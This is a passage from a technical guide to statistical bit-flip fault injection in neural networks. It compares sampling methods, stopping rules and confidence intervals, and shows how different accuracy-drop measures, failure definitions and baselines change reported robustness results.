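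### Guessing the failure rate from the weights

Ruospo and colleagues proposed data-aware sampling in 2023. With this method, the experimenter guesses the probability of failure before any injection, assuming that the more a flip changes a weight, the more likely the network is to fail.

1. For each bit position, count how often the bit is 0 and how often it is 1 across all the weights.
2. Calculate the average change in a weight when the bit flips from 0 to 1 and when it flips from 1 to 0. Combine the two averages according to how often each case occurs.
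3. Rescale the results so that the smallest change gives p = 0 and the largest gives p = 0.5. Extreme outliers also get 0.5.
4. Put each p into the sample-size formula, separately for each bit position in each layer.

For ResNet-20, this cut the bit-level campaign from 4,885,760 faults to 207,837, which is 1.21% of the population. The average margin of error within layers, checked against the exhaustive results, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 points. The per-layer sample described earlier needed more faults and gave a wider margin. For MobileNetV2, the bit-level campaign fell from 14.9 million faults to 778,951.

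The published totals imply that p is 0.5 only for bit 30, which therefore receives 152,680 of the 207,837 faults. The other 31 positions share about 55,000, an average of 89 per position in each layer. This split is reasonable for these two networks because bit 30 causes most of their failures. But each bit position has the same p in every layer, so the method cannot account for an unusually fragile layer in advance. For the bit with the smallest average change, p is 0, so the formula gives a sample size of zero.

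### Updating the guess after each round

The iterative method that Ruospo and colleagues published in 2025 needs no analysis of the weights. It starts with a small campaign at p = 0.5 and a loose margin of error, then uses the measured failure rate to plan the next round. In their ResNet-20 example, the target is a one-point margin at 99% confidence.

1. With p = 0.5 and a margin of five points, the first round injects 670 faults. The measured failure rate is 1.32%, with a margin of 1.14 points, which is slightly too wide.
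2. With p = 0.0132 and a margin of one point, the formula gives a total of 876 faults, so the second round adds 206.
3. Over all 876 faults, the failure rate is 1.28% with a margin of 0.98 points. The campaign stops. The exhaustive rate is 1.16%.

For stricter targets, the method also tightens the margin in steps. If P is the measured rate, Ê the current margin and e the target, the margin for the next round is

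e + 4P(1 − P) × (Ê/3 − e),

or simply e once Ê/3 is no larger than e. When P is near 0 or 1, the next round aims almost directly at the target. When P is near 0.5, where each extra bit of precision is expensive, it aims for a third of the current margin.

The table compares single-round campaigns at p = 0.5 with the iterative method, averaged over ten runs.

| Target margin | ResNet-20, single round | ResNet-20, iterative | MobileNetV2, single round | MobileNetV2, iterative |
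|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,625 | 980 | 16,639 | 908 |
| 0.1 points | 1,517,100 | 69,959 | 1,644,693 | 70,714 |
| 0.01 points | 15,567,517 | 5,255,416 | 76,336,021 | 6,931,371 |

At the speed of the exhaustive campaign on ResNet-20, reaching the 0.1-point margin would take about 3.6 hours instead of 3.3 days, and reaching the 0.01-point margin would take about 11 days instead of 34.

Nearly all of the saving comes from replacing 0.5 with a realistic p. If the true rate of 1.16% were known in advance, the formula would give about 760, 76,000 and 5.3 million faults for the three margins. An older iterative method, which halves the margin after each round, needed 80,734 faults for the 0.1-point target on ResNet-20, only 15% more than the new one. The new method has a clearer advantage in the number of rounds, reaching the 0.01-point target in three instead of seven.

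Iteration helps little when the groups are small and the target is strict. To reach a 0.01-point margin in every layer of ResNet-20, the iterative method injected 13.96 million of the 17.17 million possible faults, more than the 11.5 million that data-aware sampling needed. In the first layer, it injected 99.7% of the possible faults. With a target this strict, it is simpler to test every fault in the small layers and sample only the large ones.

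### Grouping values that respond alike

The effect of a bit flip depends on the stored value as well as the bit position, so Bires and colleagues divide the faults further. Their tool, TreeFI, works in five steps.

1. Record how often each value occurs in a layer. Weights can be read from the model, while activations require a run over the validation images.
2. For each bit position, split the range of values into intervals within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. A regression tree, an algorithm that looks for the most informative places to split a range, chooses the boundaries. It produced at most about 15 intervals per layer and bit position.
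3. Convert the average change in each interval, on a logarithmic scale, into a risk score r between 0 and 1.
4. Give interval k a number of injections proportional to W<sub>k</sub> × √(r<sub>k</sub>(1 − r<sub>k</sub>)), where W<sub>k</sub> is the share of values that fall in the interval.
5. Inject the faults, measure how often the top-1 prediction changes in each interval, and average these rates with the weights W<sub>k</sub>.

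Step 4 uses Neyman allocation with the risk score in place of the unknown failure rate. The score reaches 0.5 when a flip changes a value by γ times the largest fault-free value in the layer, where the user chooses γ.

With γ = 10, TreeFI needed on average 44.9 times fewer activation injections than data-aware sampling across five networks. On ResNet8, it used 34,934 injections instead of 740,354 and took 28 minutes instead of 7 hours and 13 minutes. With γ = 20, it needed on average 11.2 times fewer weight injections across three networks. Bires and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to the narrower spread of weight values, which makes grouping less effective.

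Much of the saving comes from the choice of γ. With γ = 1, the published injection counts imply an average reduction of only about 11 times for activations. Raising γ to 10 lowers the risk scores, which shrinks the planned sample by another factor of four without any new evidence that the network is safer.

The lower scores were justified on ResNet8. Bires and colleagues injected all 9.4 million activation faults in their reference set, and TreeFI's failure rates stayed within the one-point target. Moving from γ = 1 to γ = 10 changed the average error by less than 0.05 points. The researchers also repeated the ResNet8 campaign 15 times with different random seeds, which is the right way to check whether a close match was luck. However, they give no figure for how much the 15 results varied.

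The evidence is weaker for the transformers, where the savings are largest. In the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, TreeFI used 1,042 injections for all the bit positions together, while data-aware sampling used 139,778. Even if all 1,042 went to a single bit position, they could give a one-point margin at 99% confidence only if outcomes within the intervals varied no more than in a group with a 1.6% failure rate. That is possible if nearly all or nearly none of the flips in each interval cause a failure, but there is no exhaustive campaign on a transformer to confirm it. The weight results also have no exhaustive campaign to compare against. They differ from those of the older sampling methods by at most 0.044 points on average.

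### Putting the groups back together

A stratified campaign deliberately injects too many faults into some groups, so the raw share of failures means nothing for the network as a whole. If group k had x<sub>k</sub> failures in n<sub>k</sub> injections, its measured rate is p̂<sub>k</sub> = x<sub>k</sub>/n<sub>k</sub>, and the overall estimate is

p̂ = ΣW<sub>k</sub>p̂<sub>k</sub>,

with a margin of error of

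t × √(ΣW<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>p̂<sub>k</sub>(1 − p̂<sub>k</sub>)/n<sub>k</sub>).

If a group is small enough for the finite population correction to matter, its term in the sum is multiplied by the square of that correction.

In the bit-position campaign that Bhaduri and colleagues ran on ViT-Tiny, for example, 457 of 2,055 flips caused failures, a raw rate of 22%. The last column of the table shows how much one more failure in each group would add to the weighted estimate.

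| Bits | Share of all bits | Flips | Failures | Effect of one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 (mantissa) | 71.9% | 115 | 0 | 0.625 points |
| 23–29 (lower exponent bits) | 21.9% | 1,421 | 8 | 0.015 points |
| 30 (highest exponent bit) | 3.1% | 514 | 449 | 0.006 points |
| 31 (sign) | 3.1% | 5 | 0 | 0.625 points |

Weighting by the share of bits gives the 2.85% calculated earlier, close to the 2.93% from the network-wide campaign. The formula gives a margin of 0.16 points at 99% confidence. The network-wide campaign had a margin of 0.34 points with eight times as many flips, so grouping by bit position seems to have halved the margin.

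When the groups are hard to separate, an engineer can weight each result individually. Hait describes the general form, in which the weight is proportional to the probability with which the fault should have been chosen, divided by the probability with which it was chosen. The weights should not be too uneven, because a few results with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

### When a low guess starves a group

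The 0.16-point margin for ViT-Tiny is too small. Flips in the mantissa and sign bits, which make up three quarters of the bits, caused no failures, so their measured failure rates are zero and they add nothing to the calculated margin. Bhaduri and colleagues had assumed a failure rate of 0.1% for these bits and therefore tested only about five flips per position.

A sample of 115 flips is too small to test the assumption behind it. If the true failure rate for the mantissa were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample would be 89%. If the rate were 1%, the chance would still be 31%. A mantissa rate of 2.6%, the upper limit calculated earlier, would raise the network's overall failure rate from 2.85% to about 4.7%, although the ViT-Small results make a rate that high unlikely.

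The remedy is to give every group a minimum sample, whatever its assumed rate. Suppose a group holds a share W of the faults and has no failures. For it to add at most u to the upper limit on the overall rate, at 95% confidence, it needs about 3W/u injections. With u set to 0.1 percentage points, the mantissa needs about 2,160 flips and the sign bit about 94. The ViT-Tiny campaign would then have had about 4,200 flips, still only a quarter as many as the network-wide campaign.

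Assuming too low a rate does less harm when the group has some failures, because the engineer can see the wider margin in the results and narrow it with more injections. Bhaduri and colleagues planned their layer campaigns with an assumed rate of 3% and a margin of two points, but the final normalization layer had a rate of 11.11% and a published margin of 3.7 points.

The iterative method has the same weakness even though it starts from p = 0.5. For a target margin of 0.1 or 0.01 percentage points, the first round uses a margin of three points, which takes up to 1,849 faults. If none of them causes a failure, the formula gives a margin of zero and the campaign stops. At 99% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, which is 25 times the stricter target. A layer with a true rate of 0.1% would have about a one-in-six chance of showing no failures in that round.

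TreeFI has a sharpness setting, 2 by default, that controls how steeply the risk score rises from 0 to 1. If the rise is too steep, most scores end up close to 0 or 1 and those intervals receive almost no injections. Bires and colleagues tested 88 combinations of sharpness and γ against the exhaustive ResNet8 results, and 60 met the one-point target for every layer and bit position. All the combinations with a sharpness of 3 or less met it, but at 16 and above only three values of γ did.

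### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

An iterative campaign, like a sweep with sequential stopping, can end too early if its first injections happen to cause few failures. The margin formula gives a smaller margin when the measured failure rate is lower, so a campaign that stops early tends to report a rate that is too low.

One ResNet-20 run by Ruospo and colleagues shows how this happens. The target margin was 0.1 points, and the first round measured a failure rate of 1.24%. The formula above then set the second round's margin at about 0.106 points. The campaign stopped after that round, at 72,506 faults, because the measured rate had dropped to 1.10%. At the true rate of 1.16%, the margin would have been 0.102 points and the campaign would have continued.

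With about 800 failures, the effect in that run was tiny. It matters much more for a one-point target, where a campaign may end with fewer than ten failures. Suppose the true rate is 1.16%, each fault either causes a failure or does not, and the first round has 670 faults. About 34% of campaigns would find six failures or fewer and stop there. In 4.9% of campaigns, the first round would find three or fewer, and the whole interval would lie below the true rate. The nominal 99% interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 95% of the time.

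The stopping rule causes about half of these misses. With the same interval, a fixed sample of 760 faults would still miss about 2.4% of the time, because the normal approximation is poor for so few failures. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) also warns against relying on this interval when np(1 − p) is small, and it is about eight in the ResNet-20 example.

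Statisticians have taken different views of stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a "fundamental flaw" to assume that an ordinary interval keeps its confidence level under this rule. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that the same procedure is valid asymptotically, meaning that its coverage approaches the stated level as samples grow. The two positions are compatible, and which one applies in fault injection depends on the number of failures. With hundreds of failures, coverage should be close to the stated level.

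For smaller campaigns, the easiest improvement is to use the Wilson interval both to decide when to stop and to report the result. In the example above, the interval from a campaign that stopped after the first round would then exclude the true rate only if the campaign had found no failures, which happens about once in 2,500 campaigns.

An engineer can also allow for repeated checks by making each one stricter. With three planned checks, using 99.67% confidence at each gives at least 99% overall, provided that the intervals are accurate. This takes about 30% more faults. *Multistage Estimation of Bounded-Variable Means* (2008) develops a more refined scheme that bases the decision at each stage on Clopper–Pearson limits, which are calculated from the exact binomial distribution. Yaacoub and colleagues instead minimize the average sample size for a required coverage. They guarantee that coverage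 only on average over a range of failure rates that the user considers plausible, so it can be lower at any particular rate, including a very low one.

If the engineer wants to check the result after every injection, the right tool is a confidence sequence. It gives an interval for each sample size, and all the intervals simultaneously contain the true value with the stated probability, so the campaign can stop at any time for any reason. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) derives confidence sequences for finite populations, which suit a fault list in which no fault is injected twice. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals at the same sample size, which offsets some of the injections saved by stopping early.

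### Replacing injections with analysis

*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) calculates part of each fault's effect instead of choosing faults more carefully. It covers single bit flips in the FP32 weights and activations of convolutional layers. For activation faults, it examines one neuron at a time.

1. Flip every bit of the neuron's inputs arithmetically, without running the network, and calculate the resulting error in the neuron's output. Sort the errors into bins bounded by powers of two.
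2. Add an error of 1 to the neuron's output and run the rest of the network. If the predicted class changes, try smaller errors, and otherwise try larger ones, until the smallest damaging error is found. Repeat this for negative errors.
3. Calculate what share of the errors from the first step exceed these two thresholds. This share is the neuron's vulnerability factor, an estimate of the probability that a flip changes the prediction.

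The method uses one search instead of a separate run for every input bit. For weights, it examines a whole output channel at once, since each weight affects every position in that channel. It saves more time by analysing a random 10% of the channels in each layer, and only a few neurons or weights per channel. For six convolutional networks, this took 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than data-aware sampling. Analysing ResNet-34 this way took 46 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 18.5 days for the full analysis.

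Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared the full weight analysis with exhaustive injection in 15% of the channels and found a mean absolute error of 0.82 to 0.98 points. They regard this as meeting the usual one-point standard, but a mean error of one point is much looser than a one-point margin at 99% confidence. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 99% of them would fall within about 2.6 to 3.2 points. Ordinary sampling needs only a tenth to a seventh as many faults for a margin that wide as for a one-point margin, so the two methods' run counts are for different levels of precision.

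The estimation errors are also large relative to the overall vulnerability factors, which range from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2 for weights and activations together. For a network near the lower end, estimating zero for every channel might be nearly as accurate. Analysing more channels would not remove all of the estimation error, because part of it comes from rounding fault-induced errors to powers of two and treating every very large one as harmful. DeepVigor+ is useful for quickly finding fragile layers, but estimating a failure rate for a safety argument still requires injections.

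### Using fewer test images

The amount of computation in a weight campaign also depends on how many images the network classifies under each fault. *DEAR-CNN* (Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number by selecting images that are difficult for the network, because a small error is more likely to change a prediction when the top two scores were already close.

The campaign first runs the clean network once on all the test images and scores each image by the distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer, which has probability 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The injector then uses only the images with middling scores, which lie near the boundary between two classes.

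The table shows how many critical faults the selected images revealed in three CIFAR-10 networks, out of about 16,640 injected faults. A fault counts as critical if it changes the prediction for at least one of the 10,000 test images.

| Network | Images used | Critical faults, all images | Found by selected images | Found by the same number of random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.11% | 826 | 822 | 496 |
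| LeNet | 25.32% | 1,158 | 1,151 | 742 |
| MobileNet | 14.21% | 1,614 | 1,122 | 907 |

Testing on 211 selected images exposes almost every critical fault in ResNet18. At one millisecond per image, the campaign would take about an hour instead of nearly two days. For MobileNet, testing on almost seven times as many selected images still misses 30% of the critical faults. An engineer cannot tell in advance which result a new network will resemble, so it is worth checking the selection by running a few hundred of the faults on the full test set.

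The selected images are unsuitable for estimating the average share of predictions that a fault changes, because they are the easiest to disturb. Bellarmino and colleagues found that random images give accurate estimates of this average, while difficult images give estimates that are too high. The number of critical faults and this average can rank networks in opposite orders. LeNet had more critical faults than ResNet18, but the faults changed only 0.34% of its predictions, compared with 2.46% for ResNet18.

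## Reporting the drop in top-1 accuracy

The same faults can look mild or severe depending on how a researcher summarises them. The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking, as in the LeNet and ResNet18 results. Readers therefore need to know which measure a campaign used, the clean accuracy it started from and how much the trials varied.

### Seven ways to state one loss

Let A<sub>0</sub> be the clean accuracy, A the accuracy under faults and c the chance level, which is 10% for CIFAR-10. The table shows seven measures for the unhardened 8-bit CIFAR-10 network in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*. The network's clean accuracy is 95.68%, and its average accuracy at a BER of 1% is 67.95%.

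| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under faults | A | 67.95% |
| Accuracy drop | A<sub>0</sub> − A | 27.73 points |
| Relative drop | (A<sub>0</sub> − A) / A<sub>0</sub> | 29.0% |
| Retained accuracy | A / A<sub>0</sub> | 71.0% |
| Retained accuracy above chance | (A − c) / (A<sub>0</sub> − c) | 67.6% |
| Changed predictions | Changed predictions / all predictions | 27.7% to 36.4% |
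| Highest BER with a drop of at most one point | Read from the curve | about 0.07% |

"Accuracy fell by 29%" and "accuracy fell by 27.73 points" describe the same result. The numbers are close only because the clean accuracy is high. A network that drops from 40% to 30% loses 10 points, which is a quarter of its accuracy, so a report should always use "points" for a difference between two percentages.

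*Terminal Brain Damage* uses the relative drop and counts a parameter as vulnerable if a single bit flip in it can cause a relative drop above 0.1. That limit is 9.6 points for a network with a clean accuracy of 95.68%, but only 7 points for one that starts at 70%. Between 40% and 99% of the parameters were vulnerable, depending on the network. These percentages are not directly comparable with ViT-Tiny's 2.93% failure rate, because they count parameters and the failure rate counts bit flips. If flipping bit 30 of any parameter ruined the network and no other bit mattered, all the parameters would be vulnerable, but only one flip in 32 (3.1%) would cause a failure.

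Retained accuracy stays above zero even when a network is only guessing. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" is right 10% of the time, which is 10.5% of a clean accuracy of 95.68%. Retained accuracy above chance is zero for that network, and this measure can be negative if the campaign counts undefined outputs as wrong.

The two accuracies only limit the share of changed predictions to a range. At least 27.73% of the predictions must have changed to produce the drop. The share could be as high as 36.37% if the faults corrected all 4.32% of the images that the clean network got wrong and caused errors on 32.05% that it got right.

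Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, call this share the classification change rate. They flipped bits in the activations of 8-bit networks and averaged the rate over 200 trials on the complete test set. The measure needs no labels, so an engineer can also use it on images from the device's own camera. With ten classes, it levels off at about 90%, where the faulty prediction matches the clean one only by chance.

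The last measure in the table reduces the curve to a single tolerable BER, but that value depends heavily on the chosen limit for accuracy loss. The network loses 0.78 points at a BER of 0.05% and 1.22 points at 0.1%, so interpolation gives about 0.07% for a one-point limit. A five-point limit would give about 0.3%.

Vinck and colleagues compare networks by the number of faults they withstand within a 1% loss of accuracy. After training with injected faults, MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many faults as the ordinary version, and a small digit classifier withstood over 50% more. The number of faults in training always matched the number in testing, so each point on the improved curve appears to come from a separately trained network. A designer who deploys one of those networks may see a smaller gain.

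A single tolerance also doesn't show how performance changes with the bit error rate. In Schorn and colleagues' tests, the networks with the lowest validation error changed unexpectedly few predictions at low bit error rates but deteriorated more steeply at high ones.

### When faults correct a wrong prediction

Faults sometimes correct a wrong prediction. Suppose a fault-free network classifies 957 of 1,000 images correctly. A fault then makes 20 of the correct predictions wrong, corrects 5 wrong ones and changes 3 others from one wrong class to another.

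Accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, to 94.2%, because each corrected prediction cancels a spoiled one. The same cancellation affects the relative drop and both retained measures, which are calculated from the same two accuracies. The share of changed predictions is 2.8%, since all 28 changes count. Counting only failures among the images the clean network got right, as Greco and colleagues did, would give 20 in 957, or 2.1%.

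Bit errors can correct more predictions than they spoil, which raises accuracy. Rahaman and colleagues report that a protected EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-100 has a clean accuracy of 62.86% and an accuracy of 63.29% at a BER of 1%. The drop is −0.43 points, and the retained accuracy is 100.7%. This result is legitimate for one fault pattern, but it is not evidence that bit errors improve the network. Analysts should keep negative drops, because replacing them with zero would bias the average drop upwards.

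### A mean that describes no trial

When results have two peaks, as they often do for floating-point networks, the mean accuracy may be far from that of every trial. For example, if 57 of 100 trials keep an accuracy of 97.9% and the other 43 fall to 10%, the mean is 60.1%.

The average loss can also be the same for very different risks. *RAPID-DNN* uses it as an objective, but a network that loses 2 points in every trial has about the same average loss as one that loses 87.9 points in 2.3% of trials and nothing in the rest. The two might be equally acceptable for a fleet of low-cost sensors, but they would not be for a braking system.

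*An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) reports the median accuracy at each fault rate. The median describes the typical trial well when results have one peak. In the example above, however, the median is 97.9% even though 43 trials collapsed, and it would have been 10% if eight more had. The median is therefore most useful alongside the mean, because a large gap between the two indicates that the results are lopsided.

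Low percentiles of accuracy describe the bad outcomes directly. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026), a study of chips that compute inside their memory, uses the accuracy that only the worst k% of cases fall below (for example, k = 1). The researchers prefer this to the absolute worst case, which may be too rare to be a design target.

Estimating a low percentile takes many trials. A campaign of 50 trials has a 61% chance of missing all of the worst 1% of fault patterns. It takes 299 trials to have a 95% chance of including at least one. For the worst 5%, 59 trials are enough. With fewer than a few hundred trials, the 5th percentile is a more realistic choice than the 1st.

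The lowest accuracy in a campaign means little without the number of trials, because it tends to fall as more trials are run. After 59 trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of fault patterns would give a lower accuracy than the worst trial. This holds for any distribution of results if the patterns are independent.

If the device has a minimum acceptable accuracy, the most useful figure to add is usually the share of trials that fall below it. In the example, 43% of trials fall below 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 34% to 53%. When the results have two peaks, the exact limit hardly matters, and here any limit between 10% and 97.9% gives the same share.

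### Standard deviation or confidence interval

A "±" after an accuracy can give either a standard deviation or a confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much the results vary from one fault pattern to another, and running more trials does not shrink it. The confidence interval does narrow with more trials, because it describes how precisely the campaign has measured the mean.

In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz and colleagues report the standard deviation after the ± sign, so "67.95% ± 6" over 50 patterns means that results for individual patterns typically differ from the mean by about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 66.2% to 69.7%. A reader who mistook the 6 points for half the width of that interval would infer a standard deviation of about 21 points. Vinck and colleagues plot 95% confidence bands, which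 are not comparable with Stutz and colleagues' ± values.

For lopsided results, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation can include impossible values. In the example with 43 collapses, the standard deviation is 43.7 points, which would put the upper end of the range at 103.8%. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* reports an average error rate of 4.21% for single bit flips, with a standard deviation of 16.91%, so the range would extend below 0%. With that mean, the largest possible standard deviation is 20.1%, which would occur if every flip caused an error rate of either 0% or 100%. The reported standard deviation is 84% of this maximum, so the damage is close to all-or-nothing.

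### Where to draw the line for failure

Single-fault campaigns classify each result as failure or no failure, and the failure rate can change considerably with the definition of failure. In SENTRY, Bhaduri and colleagues sort each flip into the six outcomes listed earlier for ViT-Tiny. The last column of the table shows the failure rate, calculated from the published counts, if the category in that row and all more severe ones count as failures.

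| Category | ViT-Tiny (10 classes) | ViT-Small (100 classes) | ViT-Tiny failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, undefined values | Infinity or NaN | Infinity or NaN | 0.59% |
| Catastrophic, low accuracy | Below 20% | Below 10% | 2.72% |
| Mission failure | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% | 2.81% |
| Significant SDC | At least 50%, with a drop above the tolerance | At least 40%, with a drop above the tolerance | 2.93% |
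| Minor SDC | Drop within the tolerance | Drop within the tolerance | 4.35% |
| No effect | No drop, or a gain | No drop, or a gain | Never a failure |

The accuracy limits for ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small are similar after subtracting chance accuracy, although ViT-Tiny's look stricter before the subtraction. At the catastrophic limit, ViT-Tiny retains about 11% of its above-chance accuracy and ViT-Small about 10%. At the mission-failure limit, they retain 46% and 43%.

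The 20% and 50% limits separate the failures by severity but don't change the overall failure rate, which depends only on the tolerance for the drop and on undefined values. For example, a flip that reduces ViT-Tiny from 97.9% to below 50% exceeds any reasonable tolerance, so it would count as a failure even without these limits.

Bhaduri and colleagues do not state this tolerance. Depending on its value, the same flips could produce a failure rate from 2.81% to 4.35%. The published margin of 0.34 points covers only the random choice of flips, so it does not include this uncertainty. The tolerance also affects the finding that 92.8% of failures are catastrophic, a share that would be 63% if every drop counted as a failure.

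The number of test images limits how small a drop a campaign can detect. Each additional wrong prediction lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the 1,000 images used for ViT-Tiny, but by 0.78 points on the 128 used for ViT-Small. Minor drops made up 1.41% of flips for ViT-Tiny and only about 0.09% for ViT-Small. The smaller image set probably explains much of this difference, since a fault that causes an error on one image in a thousand has only a 12% chance of causing any errors on 128 images. ViT-Small's slightly higher share of "no effect" results (96.73%, compared with 95.65% for ViT-Tiny) is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust.

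### Which clean accuracy to subtract from

Protection can reduce accuracy even without faults. If a researcher measures the drop from the protected network's own clean accuracy, the result leaves out this loss.

The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters for networks trained with weight clipping, which limits the magnitude of the weights during training. It uses results from *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* and gives each network's drop from its own clean accuracy and from the unclipped network's 95.68%.

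| Weight limit | Clean accuracy | BER 0.1%, own baseline | BER 0.1%, unclipped baseline | BER 1%, own baseline | BER 1%, unclipped baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.68% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 27.73 | 27.73 |
| 0.15 | 95.58% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 8.66 | 8.76 |
| 0.1 | 95.18% | 0.76 | 1.26 | 4.11 | 4.61 |
| 0.05 | 94.56% | 0.46 | 1.58 | 1.74 | 2.86 |
| 0.025 | 92.90% | 0.30 | 3.08 | 1.08 | 3.86 |

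The network with the tightest limit has the smallest drop from its own baseline at both rates. At a BER of 0.1%, its drop is a quarter of the unclipped network's, but its accuracy under those faults is lower, at 92.60% compared with 94.46%. A designer who expects that error rate would do better with no clipping than with the tightest limit, and slightly better still with the mildest limit, 0.15, which gives 94.69%. At 1%, clipping is clearly worthwhile, and the limit of 0.05 gives the highest accuracy.

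A complete report separates the accuracy lost to protection from the accuracy lost to faults. For the tightest limit at a BER of 0.1%, protection accounts for 2.78 points and faults for 0.30, which add up to the 3.08 points in the table. Stutz and colleagues state their headline energy savings against a normally trained 8-bit network, so they include the accuracy lost to protection. Vinck and colleagues' networks had the same clean accuracy with and without fault-aware training, so their comparison had no such loss to include.

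### Normalised accuracy in the SANAI paper

A common baseline is harder to find when two protection methods come from different papers. Rahaman and colleagues compared SANAI with five earlier methods that also store their check bits inside the weights. They took the earlier results from another paper, whose networks mostly had lower clean accuracies, so they compared retained accuracy instead of accuracy itself.

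The table shows SANAI and the strongest earlier method, E3-CODE-H, under bursts of errors at a BER of 6%. The retained percentages are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Network and dataset | SANAI, clean to faulty | Retained | E3-CODE-H, clean to faulty | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.09% to 94.5% | 99.4% | 82.0% to 81.3% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.93% to 94.5% | 99.5% | 85.2% to 84.0% | 98.6% |
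| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 79.27% to 75.3% | 95.0% | 83.6% to 76.8% | 91.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 84.23% to 81.4% | 96.6% | 82.8% to 80.1% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.14% to 73.3% | 96.3% | 69.5% to 67.7% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.83% to 80.5% | 97.2% | 76.1% to 74.7% | 98.2% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 78.39% to 77.8% | 99.2% | 71.5% to 65.5% | 91.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 83.42% to 76.2% | 91.3% | 77.0% to 64.0% | 83.1% |

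Comparing normalised accuracies is fairer than comparing raw ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SANAI's accuracy is 13.2 points higher, but nearly all of that gap existed before fault injection. The difference in retained accuracy is only 0.3 points.

The ranking reverses for MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10. SANAI retains more of its clean accuracy, but E3-CODE-H ends up 1.5 points more accurate because its network started 4.3 points higher. E3-CODE-H is therefore the better choice between the two finished networks at this error rate, but retained accuracy deserves more weight when comparing the protection methods themselves. Even retained accuracy cannot fully separate the effect of the method from that of the network, because the two MobileNets were trained separately and may differ in how well they resist faults without any protection. Applying both methods to the same trained network would remove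 that difference.

Averaged over the eight rows, SANAI retains 96.8% and E3-CODE-H retains 94.6%, close to the 0.97 and 0.94 that Rahaman and colleagues report. The last two rows account for almost 90% of the difference. In three of the other six, E3-CODE-H retains slightly more than SANAI.

Rahaman and colleagues also compare critical BERs, which they define as the highest rate at which accuracy stays near its clean value. They do not state how large a drop this allows. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they give 6% for SANAI and 1.5% for E3-CODE-H. In the burst results for the same network, E3-CODE-H lost 0.0, 0.2 and 1.4 points at bit error rates of 1.5%, 3% and 6%, while SANAI lost 0.6, 1.2 and 2.3. Because E3-CODE-H lost less at every rate, applying the same limit to both methods would not give SANAI the higher critical BER in that test. The E3-CODE-H threshold comes from the earlier paper,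 so the two values may be based on different fault models or different limits.

Small differences in SANAI's image results also deserve caution because each error rate was tested with one fixed random seed. In one series for ResNet-50, accuracy rises from 78.58% at a BER of 8% to 79.05% at 10%, probably because the error pattern at the higher rate happened to do less damage. Without repeated trials, a reader cannot tell whether a one-point difference in retained accuracy would persist with a new seed.

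### An example results table

The results below are invented to show a suitable layout. They follow the simple ViT-Tiny model used earlier, in which each trial either keeps an accuracy of 97.9% or falls to 10%. Brackets contain 95% intervals. The intervals for the mean come from the Wilson interval for the share of trials that fall to 10%, which works here because each trial has only two possible outcomes.

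| BER | Trials | Mean accuracy | Mean drop, in points | Standard deviation, in points | Median | 5th percentile | Worst trial | Trials below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.9% | 0 | – | 97.9% | – | – | – |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 300 | 97.3% (95.8–97.7) | 0.6 | 7.2 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (0.2–2.4) |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 | 92.6% (89.7–94.5) | 5.3 | 20.9 | 97.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% (3.8–9.3) |
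| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 300 | 63.6% (58.7–68.3) | 34.3 | 42.9 | 97.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 39.0% (33.7–44.6) |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 60 | 10.0% (10.0–15.3) | 87.9 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% (94.0–100) |

With a one-point limit on the drop, the highest acceptable BER in this table is 10<sup>−9</sup> by the mean but 10<sup>−7</sup> by the median. If the requirement is that at most 1% of devices fall below 90%, even the results at 10<sup>−9</sup> do not show that it is met, because the interval extends to 2.4%.

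To reproduce such a table, a reader needs:

- the trained weights, with the exact number format, including rounding and whether integers are signed
- the dataset, the image preprocessing and the list of test images, especially if the campaign used a subset
- the clean accuracy of the tested network and, if it is protected, of the original network
- the definition of the BER, the number of exposed bits, the eligible bit positions and how long each flip lasts
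- the injector's code and library versions, the random seeds and the flipped positions
- the number of trials at each rate, the rule for stopping and the number of separately trained networks
- the treatment of undefined outputs, and how many there were
- the numerical value of every limit in the definition of failure
- the method and confidence level behind each interval
- the prediction for every image in every trial, from which a reader can calculate any of the measures above. At one byte per prediction, the 960 faulty trials in the example would take less than a megabyte for 1,000 images.

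## Comparing datasets, architectures and number formats

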